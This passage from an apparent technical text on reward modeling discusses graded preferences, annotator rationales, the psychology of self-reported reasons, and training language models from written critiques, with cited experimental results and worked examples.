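HelpSteer2-Preference provides a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues had annotators give both ratings and graded preferences for the same responses. The two agreed much better here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, partly because annotators rated both responses just before comparing them and the researchers combined several people's judgments. Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference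 that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data. They tried two ways of using the preference strength m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- **Margin:** −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry chance calculated with m subtracted from the gap. The preferred response has to lead by m points before the formula gives it an even chance.
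- **Weighting:** m × (−log P), with the usual P. A "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

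Ratings did better than plain comparisons, but weighting the comparisons by strength closed most of the gap. Using both kinds of data worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model raised its accuracy to 94.1%. The differences are small, and RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. So it can't show whether data on preference strength improves trade-offs across prompts, which is the main theoretical reason for collecting it.

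Annotators also found it hard to agree on how strong a preference was. Before any filtering, their agreement on direction and strength together was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers set aside outlying judgments and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference.

### Ties, grades and easier questions

Several less demanding methods fall between a forced choice and a full rating. The simplest is to allow ties. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling evaluators to answer "tie" unless one response is significantly better, which keeps trivial differences out of the data. They acknowledge that this suits only tasks where success is judged coarsely, such as by whether a plan works.

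A graded preference adds a few levels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers don't always use what they collect. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 had annotators choose among four levels, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose turning each level into a target probability z and training with

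loss = −z log P(A beats B) − (1 − z) log P(B beats A).

A tie has z = 0.5, and "A is slightly better" might have z = 0.75. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance that A is better equals z, so the best gap is 0 for a tie and log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, for a slight preference. If A is simply marked the winner, z = 1 and the best gap is infinite.

They tested this on two small models, with labels simulated by a larger reward model. On RewardBench, moving from two levels to three raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. Five levels raised the first model's accuracy to 81.0% but made no real difference to the second. In a separate test, replacing some of the wins with ties gave mixed results on RewardBench but improved accuracy on data like the training set. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit them all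 by giving every response the same score.

To make the levels precise, Liu and colleagues would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear meaning, but it again measures how many people agree rather than how much better the response is. An annotator following that instruction would mark a corrected spelling error as a strong preference if almost everyone would want it corrected. A developer who wants to know how much the difference matters should define the levels by consequences, for instance "a user could be harmed by the worse response".

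A slider allows finer answers than a choice among a few levels. In the robot studies described in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, people found comparisons with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than a slider. Learning from the slider worked better overall, although the difference was not significant in one experiment.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, use a *distinguishability query* that doesn't ask for numbers. An evaluator sees two pairs, says which is easier to compare, and gives a preference on that pair only, skipping the harder comparison. If the evaluator finds A against B easier than C against D, the learner infers that the gap between A and B is larger. Feng and colleagues report faster learning in simulated tasks, particularly classical control problems.

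With text, an easy comparison is not always an important one. A spelling error takes a second to notice, while a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph may take an expert several minutes to find. Asking "Which of these two choices matters more?" would come closer to what the developer needs. Each choice would be between a pair of responses, and the two pairs could come from different prompts.

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength in data they already have. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses information recorded alongside each choice, so annotators don't have to answer an extra question. Response time is one possible sign, but it has the same weakness as ease of comparison.

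### Choosing a form

Plain comparisons are a good choice if the developer mainly wants better answers to each prompt and evaluators can see the difference that matters. The condolence message is one example, and asking whether it deserves a 4 or a 5 would be odd.

Ratings are the better choice when a response has to meet a standard by itself. A developer who wants to remove bad examples from training data needs a cutoff. Wang and colleagues' ratings model can provide one because its scores stay close to the annotators' scale, where 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful". Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, with no natural cutoff. Separate scores also look safer when an AI judge has to check explicit requirements and ignore tone. Some responses should be scored again later under the same instructions to check that their scores haven't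 shifted.

Preference strength is worth collecting when mistakes matter far more on some prompts than on others, but annotators are not always the best source. A company that runs a medical chatbot already knows that a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence, so it can give pairs with dosing errors more weight in training without asking annotators how strong their preferences are. Annotators' ratings of preference strength are more useful for differences that no one could list in advance.

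Many projects will do best with a mixture of plain comparisons and stated strengths. If stating the strength takes 10% longer, a fixed budget buys about 9% fewer labels, which is a small loss if the strengths are reliable. A developer who doubts that they are can collect comparisons for every pair and strengths for only a sample. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that supports this. It shows that a small number of scores, growing only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, is enough to keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. They leave open how to collect such scores in practice. Before paying for a whole dataset, the developer could have several annotators state strengths for the same few hundred pairs, some trivial and some serious, and check whether the serious ones consistently get larger numbers.

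## Asking for the reason behind a choice

An evaluator who marks A as "much better" than B in the Westphalia pair may be rewarding A's length. The strength of a preference shows how much a difference matters to the evaluator, but not which difference it was. The obvious way to find out is to ask the evaluator why they chose A.

### What a stated reason adds

The bare label left correctness, length and confidence at 1/3 each, because all three hypotheses predict a choice of A. Suppose the evaluator adds, "A has the right date." Assume that evaluators who care about correctness write this with probability 0.8, and that the others write it with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives:

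| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of this reason | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| Length | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |

The learner has gained almost as much from a five-word rationale as from the label on the second Westphalia pair, which raised correctness to 0.82. That label required a pair that set correctness against length and confidence, whereas the rationale works on a pair whose label was uninformative.

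But evaluators may often cite correctness even when something else decided their choice. If they cite it with probability 0.5 when it decided the choice and 0.25 when it didn't, seeing this reason raises the probability that correctness decided the choice to only 0.5. The expected information from seeing whether an evaluator gives this reason falls from 0.36 bits to 0.04.

The update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 8 to 1 in the first case and 2 to 1 in the second. Three independent reasons at 2 to 1 shift the odds as much as one at 8 to 1, so additional reasons can make up for weak ones if the learner uses the correct ratio. If it wrongly assumes 8 to 1 for each of the three, it would estimate the probability of correctness at 99.6% instead of the justified 80%.

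An embarrassing reason can be stronger evidence than a respectable one because people are less likely to give it when it isn't true. Suppose evaluators would write "I liked that A was longer" with probability 0.2 if length decided their choice, and 0.02 if it played no part. Reading that comment would then raise the probability that length decided the choice from 1/3 to 0.83.

### Adding reasons to the training loss

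The Bradley-Terry loss has no place for text, so Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add one. They start from a basic rule of probability:

P(A beats B, and this reason) = P(A beats B) × P(this reason, given that A beats B)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log P(A beats B) − γ log P(this reason, given that A beats B).

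The first term is the usual DPO loss. The second measures how probable the written rationale is under the policy, given a prompt to explain why A is better than B. The weight γ sets how much this second term counts. The main experiments used γ = 2, and varying it between 1 and 10 made little difference.

This loss can affect the policy's answers only indirectly, since it doesn't require the policy to follow the reason when it answers a user. The same parameters produce both explanations and answers, so a model that learns to predict "A has the right date" may also become more sensitive to dates when it writes.

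Just and colleagues took 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. They told a language model which response in each pair had won, and it wrote a rationale for every pair. In the main experiments, this was the 7-billion-parameter model they then trained. GPT-4o judged the results on 512 test prompts per dataset.

On Orca, DPO needed 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of about 60% against the starting model. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate later passed 66%. The DPO model's answers were on average more than five times as long as those from the model trained with rationales. On trivia questions, the rationales raised accuracy slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7% with Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% with UltraFeedback.

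The content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on shuffled rationales, where each pair came with a reason written for another pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%.

Some of the measured gain may come from the judge, GPT-4o, because the researchers asked it which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", which told it to favor brevity. The models trained with rationales also did better on a separate benchmark that corrects for length, which suggests that brevity isn't the whole explanation.

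### Whose reasons are they?

When a model explains an evaluator's choice after the fact, it may give a plausible reason that wasn't the evaluator's. In one of Just and colleagues' examples, a model twice explained the same choice between two responses to a question about which organs secrete hormones that help keep the body in balance. In a brief explanation, the model praised the winning response for being direct and criticized the other for excessive detail. In a longer one, it praised the winner for describing the hormones in detail and criticized the other for not naming any. At least one of these explanations misdescribes the responses, and the evaluator may have had a third reason.

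The paper's theory of informative rationales doesn't address this problem. It measures how well a rationale predicts the label, so "A is better because it is the better answer" counts as perfectly informative even though it gives no reason for the choice.

The effect on length raises the same doubt. In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses were longer on average than the rejected ones, yet training with rationales produced shorter answers than DPO did. The rationales may have kept DPO from exaggerating a mild preference for length. They may also have introduced a bias toward short answers from the model that wrote them, since Just and colleagues note that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. Either effect is useful to a developer who wants short answers, but neither shows that the trained model learned the evaluators' reasons.

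### Training on reasons that people wrote

Human rationales avoid this problem, but they have not always helped. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference and then name the winner. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0%. Training on the justifications slightly raised the score on difficult chat comparisons (82.2% against 80.0%), which most resembled the annotators' task, but lowered it on math and code (84.9% against 90.9%).

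The researchers suspect that the model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than learning from people's explanations. They caution that they had fewer than 7,000 tasks and that annotators wrote their explanations in whatever form they liked.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by treating a rationale as a list of separate points. They used GPT-5 to split the human rationales in HelpSteer3 into short, specific reasons. A model under test lists its reasons before giving a verdict, and another model counts how many of the human reasons appear on that list. Each listed reason can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't get credit for several.

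In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred Response B because Response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They also noted that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it praised the emojis and B's statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking their length. Across the whole test, the two models picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini identified only about half as many of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models, all now superseded, identified only around 40%.

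For training, the researchers multiply two scores. The first is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second rewards the model for finding the human reasons and putting them near the top of its list. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. One out of one reason is a match at the first position, and two out of three at the third, so the score is

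(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

If the matches had come second and fifth, the score would have been (1/2 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.23. A wrong verdict scores zero no matter how good the reasons are.

The resulting reward model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model picks the better response. Training on verdicts alone gave scores 3 and 7 points lower and made the models' reasons less like the human ones. Training on the combined score reversed that decline, raising the share of human reasons recovered from 25% to 37%.

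The two projects differ in their data, base models and training methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, imitating an annotator's wording is a different task from finding the same faults, which is closer to what a developer wants. Neither project tested whether the reasons people gave had produced their choices.

Reward models that reason in words can also do well without human rationales. For images, *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed every open reward model in the comparison that only gave scores. For creative writing, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs in which both responses were correct and of similar length, so that the choice came down to taste. Reward models that only gave scores were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Those that wrote out an assessment first were about 30% more accurate, but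 both kinds varied widely in accuracy between genres.

Ticking reasons from a list takes people less effort. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of robot paths and offered tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". They trained a reward model on 350 such comparisons to predict both the choice and the tags. Adding the learned reward to the basic task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. That gain reflects the human feedback as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the tags contributed. Tags are easy to compare across people, but an evaluator can't tick a reason that the developer didn't list.

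### What annotators write

The justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference mostly cite the criteria the developers intended. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check each justification for a list of qualities adapted from Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy. In this check, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to the intended criteria, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or similarity to the user's writing.

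"Style" here means only tone, such as whether a response is friendly, funny or authoritative. Annotators mentioned conciseness in 19.7% of the justifications and structure in 13.5%, and both count toward the 90.1%. The low figure for style therefore doesn't show that annotators ignored length and layout.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the developers searched the justifications in both datasets for words associated with each criterion.

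| Words about | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence and clarity | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length and detail | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The developers attribute the newer dataset's lower figures to the limit of one or two sentences. People with so little space probably give their main reason and leave out the rest, so the annotators did not necessarily care less about correctness. The subject also mattered, since 62.4% of justifications for science and engineering questions used words about correctness.

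Wang and colleagues take the figures for HelpSteer2-Preference as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators also knew which reasons the developers approved of, and may have reported those. Either explanation would account for the many mentions of correctness and few of charm, and both are consistent with the finding by Movva and colleagues that annotators' stated reasons often match the features of the pairs they compared.

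### Do people know why they chose?

The best-known case for doubting the reasons people give for their choices is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

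Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a reason, they give one that would plausibly lead to such a choice, as an outside observer would. The reason they give is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Just and colleagues' model gives similarly plausible reasons when it explains someone else's label.

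Other psychologists found this too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers should ask when people have access to their reasons, not whether they ever do. They also objected that participants who saw only one version of an experiment could hardly know what the experimenters had varied. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report quite reliably what they are attending to during a task, but are less reliable when asked afterward to explain their behavior.

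Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking study in a 2014 review. A shopper who compares the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good, will tend to choose one on the right. "I chose the best quality" would then be an honest and fairly accurate report of the comparison, even though position affected the result.

The objections are reasons to trust some rationales more than others. An annotator who looked up the date of the Peace of Westphalia and found 1648 can report that step. Someone who chose between two condolence messages on a general impression has less to report, and is more likely to offer a theory about why they preferred one.

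Position could influence annotators much as it did the shoppers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of the tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues don't know whether annotators favored what they had read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. If annotators did favor what they had read last, few would have noticed it or written it down as a reason.

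Length provides a better test, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* gave annotators explicit instructions about it. They were told that length should not normally affect their choice directly, and that they should prefer the shorter response in a tie. The responses they preferred were still longer on average, by 9% for general questions and 19% for code. A reward model trained on the English data chose a short correct response over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was long. After training with this reward model, a chatbot's average answer on one benchmark grew from about 3,000 characters to more than 10,000.

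The figures show that counting the reasons in a dataset is a poor way to predict what a model will learn from its labels. Annotators may have had good reasons for choosing the longer responses, which can be more complete. Many openly mentioned detail, and the figures are not evidence that anyone hid a preference.

The reasons people give also depend partly on personal habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained each judgment. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier identified the author of a single judgment and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. With 50 judgments and explanations from the same person, its accuracy rose to 96.4%. A developer can therefore learn much more about an annotator from many explanations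 than from one. But this accuracy doesn't show that the reasons are real, since someone who habitually gives the same respectable reason would be just as recognizable as someone who reports the real one.

### A reason can be right about the standard

A rationale may still convey the evaluator's intent when it gets the cause of the choice wrong. Ben, the evaluator from the section on mixed judgments, values only accuracy but overestimates it in confident responses. He would sincerely write "A is more accurate." This leaves out the effect of A's tone on his choice, but it correctly conveys that he wants responses judged on accuracy.

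When a label comes with a reason, a developer can check whether the reason is true of the responses, which isn't possible with a bare label. If A is more accurate, Ben's label and his standard agree, and both are safe to train on. If B is more accurate, the label contradicts his standard, and the developer should correct or discard the label.

Giving an approved reason instead of the real one is a problem mainly when a developer wants to know what influenced the labels. The approved reason is still useful for teaching a learner what should count, as long as the evaluator actually holds that standard. Training on the reason together with an unchecked label gives up this advantage, because the label may still reward a confident tone even when the stated reason is accuracy.

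### Stating a reason once for many cases

A developer can convey a standard by writing it down. A principle such as "Accuracy comes before length and tone" applies to every factual question and settles a trade-off that might otherwise take many comparisons to establish.

Annotation guidelines already contain such principles. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had to prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference add that the seriousness of errors matters more than their number. In their example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets both right but names England. The first is better despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner. Without the example, annotators might disagree about what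 "serious" means.

In ordinary reward modeling, the learner is given none of this and has to infer the principles from the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference also trained a second kind of reward model, which gets scoring guidelines in its prompt and writes an analysis before giving scores. Trained on the whole dataset, it reached 82.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5% for a standard reward model. But the two started from different language models, and the written analysis depended heavily on a starting model that was already good at reasoning, so the guidelines may have contributed little to the gain. Each judgment also took more than 100 times as much computation as one from the standard model.

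Anthropic has tested a more direct use of reasons, training the model that talks to users on explanations of how it should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, or on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

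This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to apply a standard in new situations, since a model can do well on familiar cases without learning the principle behind them. But the training sets differed in subject matter as well as in how much they explained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The experiments also concern principles that a developer wrote deliberately, so they provide little evidence about the quick justifications of a paid annotator.

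Principles work best for standards that someone can state in advance, but the choice between the condolence messages was hard to reduce to a rule. Comparisons can supply cases like this, and the written reasons for the choices can show where a principle needs an exception.

### How to ask for useful reasons

The question "Why did you choose A?" encourages general explanations such as "A is more helpful," which aren't easy to check. A better question is "Which difference decided it? Quote the words." An answer such as "A has 1648 and B has 1658" is easy to check.

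It also helps if the reason names something that a small edit could change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) requires this when it asks a language model to explain a reward model's preferences, and the same wording would suit human evaluators. If the evaluator cites the date, the developer can change 1648 to 1658 in A and later show the pair again, preferably to someone who hasn't seen it. Both dates are now wrong, so an evaluator who still prefers A must have had some other reason as well.

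A justification that only praises the preferred response leaves out the trade-off, so a second question could be "What did the other response do better?" The experts who compared the advertisements for Tips noted a fault in the response they preferred, which shows what they were willing to give up.

Evaluators should be able to give a reason that the guidelines don't endorse without embarrassment. A form could offer "I preferred the tone", "I preferred the length" and "I can't say why" beside the space for text. "I can't say why" matters most for responses like the condolence messages, where evaluators who must give a reason are likely to invent one. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators were instructed to avoid phrases such as "I think that", which makes the text more uniform but may also discourage them from admitting that a choice was a matter of taste.

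A reason written during the comparison is more likely to reflect what the evaluator noticed, but asking for it can change the choice. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams. Those who first analyzed their reasons agreed much less with expert tasters than those who simply gave ratings did. Having to justify a choice may help with factual questions, because it may prompt an annotator to look up the date, but with matters of taste it may shift attention to whatever is easiest to describe.

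To measure how much asking for reasons changes annotators' choices, a developer can ask a random half of the annotators for reasons and compare the two groups' choices. If the choices hardly differ, the developer can collect reasons for a sample of pairs and leave the rest as plain comparisons. If they differ, experts should judge some of the disputed pairs before the developer decides which group's labels to use.

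## Asking for a critique of one response

When evaluators explain a choice, they usually describe how the two responses differ. If both answers to the Westphalia question gave the wrong year, 1658, an evaluator might prefer the clearer one and never mention the error. An evaluator who critiques a single response compares it with what it should have been, and so can identify a fault that every available response shares.

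Suppose an evaluator writes about Response B, "'1658' is wrong. The user asked for a fact, so the year has to be right. Change it to 1648." The evaluator has identified the error, named the requirement it breaks and given the correction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, use book recommendation to show what a score leaves out. One system suggests finance books to a reader of fantasy, and another suggests fantasy books the reader has already finished. Both may get the same low score, but the first needs to change genre and the second needs to find new titles in the same genre.

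### How much a critique can save

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze when a learner learns faster from words than from scores. In their main example, a learner must find a hidden solution with L steps and S options for each step. They measure difficulty by the longest run of attempts in which two explanations can fit all the feedback so far but imply different rewards for the next attempt.

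A combination lock with five dials of ten digits has the same structure, with L = 5 and S = 10. The last column shows how many attempts a systematic learner might need to open it.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Attempts for the lock, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole attempt is right | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 46 |
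| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 |
| The full solution | Constant | 2 |

Most of the saving in search comes from locating the fault, which lets the learner solve one step at a time. A correction then removes the search within each step. The example favors critiques because each step is objectively right or wrong.

The theory also assumes that the learner has the right explanation among its candidates and can detect when a critique contradicts an explanation. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that no wrong explanation fits it better, on average, than the right one. Xu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, learning from critiques is no harder than learning from rewards if the critiques reveal every difference that the reward would reveal.

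Ben, the evaluator who overestimates the accuracy of confident responses, would violate the assumption about bias. He would sincerely criticize hedged responses as inaccurate, and the explanation "Ben wants a firm tone" might fit his critiques better than "Ben wants accuracy". More critiques from Ben would then make the learner more certain of the wrong explanation.

### Inferring weights from the words

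A learner can treat a critique as evidence about how much the evaluator values each feature. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a game in which a player steers a robot to collect colored shapes. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only a second player, the teacher, can see the values. After each round the teacher sends messages in whatever words they like.

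The method has four steps.

1. Classify each message as praise or blame ("Not a good move"), an instruction ("Top left would have been better") or a description ("I think Yellow is bad").
2. Identify the features it refers to. For praise or blame, these are the features of whatever the robot just collected. For an instruction, they are the features of the objects in the place the teacher named.
3. Measure the tone with a standard sentiment tool, which gives a positive or negative number.
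4. Update the estimated value of each feature by Bayesian linear regression, which assumes

tone = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise,

where f is the share of the message that concerns a feature and w is that feature's value to the teacher.

Each w starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. Suppose the robot has collected one pink square and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a tone of +17. The message concerns each object equally, so f is 0.5 for both, and both estimates rise to 16.3. The standard deviation of each falls only to 3.6, because the learner can't tell which object the praise was for. If the teacher instead writes "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a tone of +13, the estimate for blue squares rises to 12.7 and its standard deviation falls to 0.7. A description lets the learner tell which features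 are valued, which neither general praise nor a choice between the Westphalia responses does.

Sumers and colleagues paired 148 people with three artificial learners. A learner that followed the four steps literally averaged 34.7% of the highest possible total, and a neural network trained on earlier games averaged 35.0%. A "pragmatic" learner used the same steps but also assumed that a feature mentioned in a neutral tone is good and that a feature the teacher leaves out is not useful. It averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score.

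The assumption about omitted features suits a game in which teachers point out what to collect, but it would be risky for a chatbot. An evaluator who complains about a date probably left out clarity because the response was already clear, so a learner would be wrong to lower the value it assigns to clarity. The literal and pragmatic learners also relied on a short list of colors, shapes and synonyms that the researchers had prepared, and no such list exists for the qualities of prose.

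### Learning from "more" and "less"

Yang and colleagues, who objected that a person has to watch two robot movements to supply one bit, let people comment on one movement instead, with phrases such as "move farther from the stove". The robot first has to learn what such phrases mean. The researchers collected pairs of movements together with phrases describing how they differ, and trained a model to represent movements and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space. They trained it so that

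phrase ≈ second movement − first movement.

When a person later criticizes a movement, the robot adds the phrase to it and gets an imaginary, improved movement. Two kinds of comparison follow, and the robot trains on both with the Bradley-Terry formula:

- The improved movement beats the one the person saw.
- The improved movement beats those that other phrases would have produced, since the person could have asked for more speed but chose to mention the stove.

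Unlike a choice between two movements, the second kind shows which improvement matters most. This assumes that people mention the most important fault rather than the most obvious one, which they are more likely to do when critiquing a robot arm's movement near a hot pan than a long text.

Ten people tried both methods with a real robot that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average and spent 11.3% less time per query with it, even though they had to type. Nine of the ten found the language method time-efficient, but only one said the same of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient, which suggests that finding the words took some effort. The robot could interpret only comments about objects in its training data.

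### Revising the response

Language models already understand many words, so developers can skip inferring weights and have the model act on the critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders the training methods by how much of the critique they preserve. They range from training the model with the full critique in view to reducing it to a single number.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start with a short exchange in which the model answers a prompt, a critic comments on the answer, and the model revises it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange taught the model to revise well but hardly improved its first answers. Users want a good first answer and will seldom supply a critique, so the researchers tried two ways of giving the model the benefit of a critique when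 the user doesn't provide one.

The first is to learn the revision. Training makes a good revision more likely as a direct answer to the original prompt, with the critique removed. The size of the update depends on

reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts.

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and all four revisions are correct. Each revision then gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model learns from it. If the formula instead subtracted the average reward of the revisions, as is common in this kind of training, each would get 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from a critic who was always helpful.

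The other way is to learn the critique. The model practices predicting what the critic will write about its answer, with the loss

−log P(critique, given the prompt and the answer).

A critique gives the model something to learn from every failure, though it does not show the model a corrected answer. With rewards alone, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to get any useful signal.

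The table compares first answers after training. The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Learning the revision | Learning the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Competition math (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
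| Varied writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest on the puzzles and the stories, where the test closely resembled the training tasks. To check whether the words mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Learning the revision then worked much less well.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on written feedback without converting it to a score. The model learns to produce responses that match a given piece of feedback, much as an image generator learns to produce pictures that match a caption. Nobody has to decide what score a mixed review such as "accurate but cold" deserves.

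### Pooling critiques across attempts

A model in training usually makes several attempts at the same prompt, and they may fail in different ways. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use these failures in a method called GOLF, described in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*.

1. The model writes a group of responses, and a critic gives each one a reward and a critique.
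2. All the failed responses and their critiques go into one new prompt, and the model writes a group of revisions from it.
3. If almost every original response failed, one successful revision replaces a failed response in the group. The model then has at least one good example to learn from.
4. The model trains both on answering and on revising.

For open-ended chat, the reward depended on whether the critic preferred a response over a fixed answer from GPT-4o. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks.

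| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Reward only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Reward, and a critique of each response separately | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

The third row uses the method of *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which revises responses using only their critiques. In this test it added almost nothing to the reward, so the value of a critique depends heavily on how training uses it. Pooling attempts seems to help because one may contain an idea that another lacks. Huang and colleagues found that removing the critiques from GOLF lowered performance on open-ended tasks by 18.9%, and removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%.

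GOLF's lead over separate critiques on Llama may be overstated. Nearly half of it comes from one measure, a length-corrected win rate of 69.7%. That would be 61% better than training on the reward alone, but the paper's discussion of the same benchmark reports an improvement of 12.7%. The smaller gain on Qwen is probably more reliable.

GOLF also matched the final performance of reward-only training in fewer steps, which Huang and colleagues describe as 2.2 times the sample efficiency. But every step requires a second group of responses, so the saving in computation must be smaller.

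### Do human critiques work as well?

Both projects used a critic with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learners had, so part of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from a large model to a small one. In mathematics, GOLF's critic also had access to the correct answer. One form of critique in *Critique-GRPO* reads "The generated solution is incorrect, the ground truth is 7/25", which reveals the answer. This kind of critique isn't available for tasks such as writing a condolence message, where nobody can supply a ground truth.

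*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) provides better evidence about human critiques, because the 8-billion-parameter model that revised the responses was the same one later trained. Annotators read long answers based on a source document, highlighted passages they disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote one highlighted passage at a time. Each new version formed a training pair with the one before it, so a response with five faults produced five pairs, each with a single intended difference.

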